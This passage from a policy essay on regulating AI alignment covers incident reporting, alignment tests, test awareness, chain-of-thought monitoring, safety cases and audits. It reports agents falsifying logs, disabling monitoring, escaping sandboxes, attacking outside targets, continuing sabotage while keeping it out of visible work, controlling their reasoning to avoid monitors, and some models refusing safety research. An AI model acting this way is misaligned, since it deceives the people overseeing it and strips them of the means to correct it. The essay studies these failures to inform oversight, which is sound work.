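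A target based on the count would punish that developer for improving and reward one that switched off its monitoring. In September OpenAI voluntarily published six reports of agents behaving badly, including covering up mistakes and presenting invented data as fact, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. A developer that published nothing that month may have had safer agents, weaker monitoring or less willingness to disclose incidents, and outsiders could not tell which.

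The last factor may be large. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it acknowledged more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, the public heard about at most a third of them. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish incidents and covers few of this kind, so the gap doesn't prove a breach. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address such behaviour and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

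Regulators could estimate what a developer misses by comparing its reports with those from outsiders. If members of the public reported 20 incidents involving a company's models, and the company had already reported 8 of them independently, its reports probably capture around 40% of such incidents. If it filed 27 reports in total, the true number of incidents would be about 68. The method fails for incidents that never leave the company's computers, because no outsider can report those.

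Lawmakers can also reduce the incentive to stay silent. A report to the AI Office is not an admission of wrongdoing, and LawAI suggests going further with a "safe harbor" like the one in aviation, which protects people from sanctions when they report incidents. The protection would have to cover only the report, not the conduct behind it, or a careless developer could avoid sanctions for that conduct by reporting it.

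### What a mandate could force

A reporting deadline pushes developers to keep logs good enough to reconstruct events, run systems that detect unusual behaviour, and employ people with time to investigate it. But if the deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, the developer can avoid much of this pressure by monitoring less. LawAI therefore recommends also requiring developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures.

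A requirement to take "reasonable" steps to detect incidents would be a process duty. A performance standard could instead require developers to detect staged incidents within 24 hours. For example, testers chosen by the regulator would have an agent try to contact an outside server from a sealed test environment or tamper with its own log. Only a few of the developer's executives would know in advance. If developers had to catch at least 18 of 20 staged incidents a year, one that catches 95% of incidents would pass about 92% of the time, while one that catches only 70% would pass about 4% of the time. This test would be far more reliable than having three teams search for a jailbreak.

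Staged incidents would be a less realistic test than real ones. Hundreds of agents that cooperate and fake their records are harder to catch than a tester following a script, and developers could tune their monitoring to the drills. The regulator would need to base new drills on recent incidents, which is one reason to collect the reports.

Companies already log what their agents do, but the Hugging Face agents falsified some of those logs. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Bonta's complaint, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Developers will need records that agents can't alter and monitors that agents can't switch off, and a detection standard would force developers to build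 them.

The deadline is ready for a mandate, because a date stamp is easy to check and a legislature can shorten the limit later. The mandate needs a list of events that anyone can recognise. LawAI proposes that developers report any theft of unreleased weights, any case of a model getting around its developer's controls and any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not it does harm. The Hugging Face attack would qualify without a debate about catastrophic risk. The duty should also cover all of a developer's models, whatever their size, including unreleased ones.

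A detection standard is close to ready. The measure is workable, and a legislature could now set a 2028 deadline for developers to reach a pass mark, but it would first have to give someone the staff and legal power to run the drills. California's Office of Emergency Services can receive incident reports but has no specific authority to test whether developers can detect the incidents they would need to report.

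## Whether alignment can be measured well enough to mandate

A staged incident can show whether a developer would catch an agent that tampers with its logs. Alignment assurance goes further and requires justified confidence that the agent wouldn't tamper with them even when nobody is checking. Developers and government institutes already measure a lot of relevant behaviour, and the newest models do better than their predecessors on many of these measures. A mandate would have to turn some of those measurements into a compliance test.

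### What developers and institutes measure

The simplest method is a fixed test, in which testers give a model a task and an opportunity to break a rule while doing it. OpenAI ran a set of these tests before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and compared the results with those for GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier. In one test, testers check whether the model retries an action after a second model, which reviews risky commands, has blocked it. In another, they give the model hacking problems so hard that some may be impossible, and place an easier but off-limits target nearby. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research job and counted how often they falsified data.

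| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed a blocked action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning, such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the off-limits target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeyed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak, in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in Apollo's research job | 36% | 0.17% |

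These are large improvements, and OpenAI can't have produced them all by training on the tests. It wrote the blocked-action and warning tests after training Astra. It also built no training environments to match the hacking test, although it penalised cheating in other tasks.

Fixed tests cover only the failures their designers thought of, so OpenAI also simulates ordinary use. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and froze each conversation at a late point. Astra and Sol each wrote the next turn, while another model imitated the software tools. A monitor then rated the severity of the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at that level and Sol 73, and neither received any at level 4. Chance would rarely produce so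 large a gap. But Astra did worse in one category, searching for credentials. When a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a secret access key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

The UK's AISI concentrates on whether models would sabotage safety research, because developers increasingly use models to do that research. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (UK AISI, April 2026) describes 297 scenarios in which a model works unsupervised as a research agent inside an AI company. AISI tested four Claude models and found no spontaneous sabotage. The earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also found no confirmed sabotage in four models, though two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the newest models in the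 April tests, almost never refused.

The institute then made the test harder by giving each model a work history in which another model had already begun to sabotage the project. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning while its visible work looked innocent, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. The situation is artificial, although a model could inherit another model's work in a company that runs several.

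OpenAI also gives AI agents a large computing budget to hunt for failures, a method it calls adversarial auditing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish tasks, deleted validation checks that were in the way and made up records without telling the user. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on the same work, notes that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often failures happen in use.

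The remaining method, interpretability, examines a model's internal activity. Anthropic used it on Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. The analysis indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. Testers who saw only the behaviour could have put it down to carelessness.

### When a model recognises the test

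All of these results are harder to interpret if the model detects that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the share of tests in which a model's written reasoning referred to being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Models detect synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses, and obstacles that look deliberately placed. Infobae reports that OpenAI finds this ability grows with each generation, so a setting that seemed realistic to one model can look fake to the next.

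| Setting | Model | Runs in which the reasoning mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning setting | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's deception tests, maximum reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding tasks at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding tasks at OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
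| Real conversations used to build those simulations | Several models | 0.76% |

The rates differ too much between settings to compare across them, but within each setting the newer model mentions tests more often. Other developers have seen the same trend. Anthropic reported significantly more reasoning about tests in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter commentary on OpenAI's November system card, describes a further increase in GPT-6.2. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is also much more aware of tests than its predecessor, though Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* finds mixed evidence on whether this changes its behaviour. In one case, Argon's reasoning shows it decided against a way of cheating because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Deciding not to cheat is good behaviour, but the stated motive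 might not apply where no researcher is looking.

How much this matters depends on the share of tests a model recognises. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate q when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate will be q(1 − r). If Astra recognised only the 50.6% of Apollo's runs in which it mentioned a test, its true rate would be about twice the measured one, and a regulator could correct for that. If it recognised 99.9% of the runs, usually without mentioning it, the true rate would be a thousand times the measured one.

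The evidence doesn't settle which of these is closer to the truth. UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to, but models may not do this unprompted. Anthropic reports that its models are sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it. OpenAI removed every simulated task in which Astra or Sol mentioned a test and still found 57% fewer severe flags for Astra, which suggests that the improvement is real. But that check misses cases in which a model noticed the test and didn't mention it.

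Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. According to Infobae, a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's warning test and in similar cases from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test runs and, mistakenly, in 4.6 to 23.5% of the real cases.

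The model's belief about what the testers were looking for mattered most. It respected the warning 61.3% of the time when it worked out that they wanted it to, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought they were checking whether it would resist malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched the test and real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

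AISI faced the same ambiguity with Astra. The institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. But AISI notes that models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions in real security incidents.

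### What written reasoning still reveals

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers have other models check it for signs of bad intent. This is valuable because actions alone are often ambiguous. If a model does poor work on a safety experiment, its reasoning may reveal whether it was trying. Many of the figures above, including the severity ratings and the counts of models that noticed a test, also come from reading chains of thought.

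OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's, mostly because it is shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when the two models' reasoning was of similar length, but it remained in a few tests. In one, researchers inserted material that changed Astra's answers, and Astra's reasoning gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the material.

Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except a history question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly.

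Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI asked Astra to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of its ability more than its inclination. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In one test, researchers instructed Astra to sabotage OpenAI's code while doing a genuine task, and a monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well, because Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that calls in security staff.

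The trend still worries researchers because a model that needs less written reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read. AISI's evaluations suggest that the length of task Astra can do without reasoning text has grown about tenfold. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass a model's work through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. OpenAI is quite confident that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on how readable reasoning should be.

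Readability is easier to measure than alignment, because testers plant the sabotage themselves and know what the monitor should catch. But AISI warned in November 2026 that the way testers choose the attacks can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

### Applying the readiness test

Alignment has no agreed unit of measurement. A weight-security rule can specify the attacker a lab must withstand, and a safeguard rule can specify how many hours of expert effort a safeguard must withstand, but alignment has no equivalent. In OpenAI's results, Astra's rate of bad behaviour is 0%, 0.063%, 3.4% or 19%, depending on the test. To average these figures, a regulator would have to decide how many ignored warnings are as bad as one attack on a stranger's server.

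The result also depends heavily on how testers word the task. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of AISI's hacking exercise, but in only 2 of 500 after AISI changed the instructions to forbid internet access more explicitly.

Repeatability is a smaller problem, because software can run the same scenario thousands of times. With 60 failures in 499 runs, the coefficient of variation is about 12%, slightly above the 10% limit that NHTSA applies to crash-test dummies. Doubling the runs would reduce it to under 9%. A regulator could therefore get a fairly stable rate for a specified failure in a specified scenario.

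Validity is harder to achieve. By the earlier formula for clean trials, 3,000 clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 0.1%. If the model treated only 30 of those runs as real, they rule out only a rate above about 10%.

The same problem makes alignment tests unusually easy to game, even by accident. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect an emissions test, but a model can learn to recognise tests during ordinary training. A developer that trains its model to pass a known test may also teach it to recognise that test.

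Engineers have a way to reduce a failure once somebody has specified it. Astra's results are evidence of this, and Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had reduced specified failures. There is no comparable method for failures that nobody has specified.

Independent checking is also weak. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on only two. Because the testing was short and Astra showed high rates of test awareness, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI also relies on its own models as judges. It used GPT-5.4 to look for signs in Astra's reasoning that the model was tailoring its behaviour to its graders, and Sol to judge whether simulated conversations looked real. Sol mistook the simulation for the original 42.6% of the time, close to the 50%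 expected from a perfect imitation. But Astra is more capable than Sol and may notice flaws that Sol misses.

Regulators could easily raise the pass mark over time, but they would have to keep replacing the test as models learned to recognise it. Developers currently rely on judgement to combine the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the same rating for a later model, but describes the company's risk assessments as "a function of vibes". That may be harsh, given how much of its evidence the company publishes, but no outsider could check a rating of "low" against a measurement.

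### The model that OpenAI shelved

The best argument for using alignment tests anyway is that one set of them stopped a model's release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model deceived more than its predecessor, went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

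The decision had a commercial cost. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model showed less "model laziness" than its predecessor, meaning it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If OpenAI had measured only how well the model completed its work, it might well have released it.

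The tests and the bar were OpenAI's own, and no law would have stopped the company from lowering the bar. The bar also depends on which tests exist at the time. OpenAI released Sol in July and only later wrote the test in which Sol attacked an off-limits target in 55.4% of runs.

OpenAI planned to find the root cause of the deceptive behaviour, keep the same base model and use training that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. By November it had published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz summarises as showing similar alignment scores, more awareness of tests and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitoring of its reasoning. Those results could come from a successful repair or from a model that had become better at spotting the tests.

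### How much a pass or a failure proves

Testers can show with one clear example that a model will deceive its users in some circumstances, but to show that it never will, they would have to test every circumstance, including ones that nobody has thought of and ones in which the model is sure it isn't being watched. AISI has pointed out that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it is confident of success, and that AISI's method might not catch this.

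A failed test can change a regulator's estimate of the danger much more than a passed one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would work against its developer in real use. The regulator's test catches 30% of such models and wrongly fails 2% of sound ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 20% to 15%. If it fails, the chance rises to 79%.

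That advantage depends on sound models rarely failing. If the test wrongly fails 20% of them, because they treat the scenario as a game or misread what the testers want, a failure raises the chance that a model is unsound from 20% to only 27%. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that false failures may be common in some tests. A failure is therefore good evidence only if the testers can show that the model took the situation seriously, or would have behaved the same way if it had.

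A law could still use failures if it targets a specific behaviour and isn't presented as a measure of alignment as a whole. For example, it could prohibit the release of any agent that attacks systems outside its assigned task in more than one in 1,000 simulated runs. Astra exceeded that limit in AISI's exercise, at 12% with the vaguer instructions and 0.4% with the explicit ones. The rule would therefore be technology-forcing, because the most capable model OpenAI had released by September couldn't meet it. The regulator would need at least 3,000 runs per model to check compliance, which is practical because the runs are mostly automated.

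The regulator should write new scenarios for each model after training ends, as OpenAI did with some of its tests. It should also use several versions of the instructions so that the result doesn't depend on one sentence. A failure should block the release while testers investigate whether the model thought the attack was real. An immediate fine would be hard to justify because a model may often fail for harmless reasons.

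As with incident reports, developers need a reason to keep looking for failures on their own. The regulator's tests should therefore decide whether a model can be sold, and a developer that finds and fixes a failure before those tests shouldn't face a penalty for finding it. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 shows that a company will sometimes act on bad results voluntarily, but a less cautious competitor could have released the same model.

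This kind of mandate would probably make the specified failure rarer. It could also make the failure harder to detect if developers trained their models on similar tests and the models learned to behave well only when they recognised a test. Passing would show only that a model had avoided certain mistakes in certain scenarios, so the regulator would have no basis for certifying it as aligned.

### What would make alignment measurable

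Researchers are working on several parts of the problem, most directly by making tests more realistic. OpenAI expects to do this continually as models improve, and AISI wants automated methods that search hard for failures without making the scenario implausible. AISI is also running follow-up experiments to learn whether Astra's attacks depend on its belief that the environment is fake. A regulator could use the results to decide whether to count those attacks.

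A second need is to compare test results with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen attempted. By doing this for many models and behaviours, researchers could learn which tests predict behaviour in use and how large their errors are. NHTSA makes a similar comparison for its crash-test dummies. Models are also less likely to treat real use as a test. But a rare, catastrophic act might not appear in real-use data until it was too late, so the comparison would work best for common, minor failures.

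OpenAI also wants evidence that doesn't depend on the chain of thought. It is studying monitors that read a model's internal activity, training that encourages models to confess, and ways to keep reasoning readable without teaching models to disguise it. The company says it won't accept further loss of monitoring ability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Each of these methods would need its own validation, because readings of internal activity can also be wrong.

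Outside researchers may also learn more by studying how a developer trained its model than by testing the finished product. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced that Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's part as a team of six working there for four months to assess four claims:

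- training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers
- strong tests don't provoke subversion
- models haven't attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

This matches the goal better than any single test, because a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might still leave traces in its training history. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not the removal of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

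Apollo's work could show how much confidence a well-informed outsider can reach, and how much access that takes. But it wouldn't give a regulator the kind of measurement Judge Peck wanted for cars, because Apollo's researchers would have to weigh training records, test results and monitoring data against one another, and two competent teams could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

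## What a law can require while alignment cannot be measured

A regulator without a sound test of alignment can still require developers to explain their reasoning, open their records or let outsiders study their models. Researchers, campaign groups and developers have proposed several ways to do this.

| Requirement | Who judges it | What it tells a regulator about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A safety case | Company executives today, a regulator if a law required one | How well the developer's evidence supports its claim |
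| Proof that risk is below a limit | A regulator | Nothing reliable until someone can estimate the risk |
| An independent audit | Outside auditors | Whether the developer's account of its tests and controls is true |
| Minimum standards for safety frameworks | Government examiners | Whether the developer's plan meets a minimum, and whether the developer follows it |
| Research funding and access for outsiders | Nobody gives a pass or fail | New evidence, possibly including better tests |

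Most of these are process duties, but some include parts that a regulator could test, and a mandate could start with those.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do so.

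Suppose a company wants a coding agent to carry out 100,000 tasks inside a sandbox, a sealed part of its network. Its safety case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will not cause serious harm by working against the company | The three steps below |
| Step 1 (unsupported) | The agent almost never tries to | 3,000 simulated tasks without an attempt |
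| Step 2 | A monitor catches most attempts | The monitor caught 95 of 100 attempts that testers planted |
| Step 3 | An attempt that the monitor misses can't get out of the sandbox | Testers tried to break out for a month and failed |

Today's evidence can't support step 1. If the agent behaves in real work as it does in tests, the 3,000 clean runs imply at most about 100 attempts in 100,000 tasks, and the monitor would miss around five of them. If the agent believed only 30 of those runs were real, it might make up to 10,000 attempts, and the monitor would miss around 500.

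The other two steps have better evidence because testers can stage the attempts, but neither is secure. An agent that wanted to avoid the monitor might use subtler methods than the testers did. OpenAI's containment failed in July and again in September, when an agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

Developers could once skip all three steps by showing that their agent wasn't capable of serious harm. In an older account of its plans, AISI wrote that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, because those models lacked the abilities needed for severe risks such as an irreversible loss of human control. This argument is much harder to make, at least for cyberattacks, now that about 700 agents have joined an attack on another company.

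Researchers have been working on a replacement since 2024, when *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* sketched an argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe by scheming (covertly working against its developers). The collaborators, including researchers from AISI and METR, warned that the sketch lacked details crucial to a strong case.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

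*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. A colleague must write a dissent looking for holes in the training team's case, and the team must answer it. The senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested and to set thresholds that block a run.

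The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research. This means OpenAI is relying mostly on step 3 of the example, which is sensible while the model stays in a sandbox. Once staff and customers give the model access to their own computers and accounts, the company has to rely more on step 1, the step with the weakest evidence.

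A developer told to argue that its system is safe may reason backwards from that conclusion, which can turn the safety case into paperwork. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises this objection and quotes Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher who expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases made him notice, for example, that a failure can be too rare to appear in tests and still common enough to happen in use. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 74% chance of never appearing in 3,000 tests, but it would happen many times a day in a busy service.

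Clymer's reply is a good reason for a developer to write a safety case, but a weaker reason for a law to require one, because a company that writes the document only to satisfy a regulator may not do the thinking. The dissent report partly addresses this problem, although the dissenter works for the same company. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would give the board and technical staff vetoes too, and wants OpenAI to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He thinks the full list would be far better than current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

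A legislature could require the document and the dissent, and give the regulator a veto alongside the company's executives. The automatic pause is the easiest part to turn into a performance standard, because an inspector could trigger a test alert, ask staff not to respond, and time how long the run takes to stop.

### Proof that risk is below a limit

Some safety researchers want a stricter rule, called affirmative safety. A regulator would set a maximum acceptable risk, and a developer would have to show that its model stayed below that limit before going ahead. If the evidence were unclear, the developer would have to wait. A safety case is only a form of argument, and does not by itself set a risk limit or put the burden of proof on the developer.

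If a law limited the chance that a model causes a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 per year, showing compliance from experience alone would take about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, by the 3/n rule. Nuclear engineers, who face the same problem with reactor accidents, estimate how often individual pumps and valves fail and combine the figures. An AI developer could try the same with the steps in its safety case, but it has no measured rate of models turning against their developers to start from.

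The calculation would then depend on guesses. If a developer puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 1%, the chance that the monitor misses it at 5% and the chance that containment fails at 2%, the result is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. If the chance that the model is dangerous should have been 20%, the result is 1 in 5,000 and the developer fails. The regulator could not determine from the test results which guess was right.

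Expert opinion won't settle it either. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will cause human extinction at around 50%, and adds that nobody can test such predictions. Irving's estimate is about the technology as a whole, not any one model, but a regulator that accepted it would make very different decisions from one that accepted Anthropic's rating of "low" for its own models.

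Defenders of affirmative safety can reply that this uncertainty justifies the rule, because developers know most about their models and profit from them, and so should bear the burden of not knowing whether a model is safe. That position is coherent, but it means that a strict limit on misalignment risk would work as a ban on the most capable models until alignment research improved. A legislature that wanted such a ban should say so openly. Otherwise, developers would produce numbers that met the limit, and regulators would have little basis for rejecting them.

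OpenAI's leaders have proposed a version that avoids estimating the risk directly. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model. The proposal did not specify who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would have.

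Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability pᵢ to each actual next token in a text of N tokens, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gave every correct token a probability of one-quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would score lower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders can't check them. Perplexity is a poor trigger on its own because a developer could make a model much more capable without crossing the threshold.

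Choosing monitoring for the first threshold is more useful for a mandate, because testers can plant sabotage and count how much of it a monitor catches. A law could therefore require a minimum catch rate before a developer trains a more capable model. Meeting that rate would show that the developer could probably notice certain kinds of misbehaviour, but not that the model was aligned. Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

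### Independent audits

Outside auditors could check the evidence in a safety case without trusting the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. Several of its co-authors work at organisations that do such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
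|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly particular systems, with more reliance on information from the company | Peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

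A law could therefore require AAL-1 now and probably set a date for AAL-2. The AAL-2 requirement would be mildly technology-forcing, since it goes beyond current practice but the main obstacles seem to be access and trained staff. Brundage and colleagues want companies close to the frontier to run pilots at AAL-3 and later AAL-4, and want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for the research behind them.

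But even AAL-4 rules out deception only by the company, and an honest developer can be wrong about its model. In the safety case above, an auditor could confirm that the company ran 3,000 simulated tasks and that none contained an attempt, but could not tell any better than the developer whether the model had recognised the simulation. An audit of alignment evidence would therefore be valuable for catching a developer that exaggerates or leaves out bad results, but it can't measure alignment.

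The annual audits that Illinois will require from January 2028 are narrower, since they check a developer against a framework it wrote itself. A developer whose framework promised little about loss of control could follow it perfectly. An annual check would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make a finding misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. OpenAI's last two summer releases were eight weeks apart, and at that pace a developer would release about six models between annual audits.

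Brundage and colleagues list the risk that auditing becomes a "checkbox exercise" among their most urgent challenges. Auditors who depend on developers for fees have a reason to ask easy questions, and reading a developer's raw records is expensive (METR's Hugging Face investigation took $400,000 of computing credits). Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming ones the company picked. They also want standard contracts, to keep developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Finally, they propose a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies.

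In California, the 2025 text of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state, and the 2025 text of SB 813 gave a defence in some injury lawsuits to developers certified by an approved private body. A legal defence would encourage developers to seek certification, but it is risky for alignment because the certificate would protect a developer even though the certifier couldn't verify that its system was aligned.

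### Minimum standards for safety frameworks

Existing state laws let the developer decide how good its safety framework has to be. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would have a federal regulator decide instead. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes binding minimum standards for these frameworks. The standards would apply to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each framework would have to cover five kinds of risk, including autonomy, which covers misalignment and loss of control. For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests for it, why those tests are sufficient, what result would make it act, and when it would tell the government.

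ARI separates two questions that Illinois's audits largely combine. The first is whether a developer followed its framework, which is a technical check against a published document. The second is whether the framework was good enough, which ARI considers a public policy judgement that the government should never delegate. Government staff would assess both at first, because ARI thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists. A standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine each developer's practices while other staff tested its models. Private verifiers could later take over some compliance checks, and their fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controls.

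Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because they don't want to depend entirely on governments for expertise and speed. ARI worries about capture, since developers would pay their own examiners. For alignment, ARI has the better case on who should decide whether a framework is adequate. There is no agreed test, so the decision is mostly a judgement about how much uncertainty the public should accept, and a private firm has no special authority to make it. The government would still need people who understand the evidence, and the American centre that tests AI models is small.

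The minimum could also force technology. ARI says the regulator should take account of what developers have shown to be feasible without treating it as a ceiling, and that the standards should never allow a lower margin of safety than before. Such standards would work well for weight security, but for alignment they could reward models for recognising the official test. The pass rate would then rise while the real margin of safety might be shrinking, and the regulator couldn't tell.

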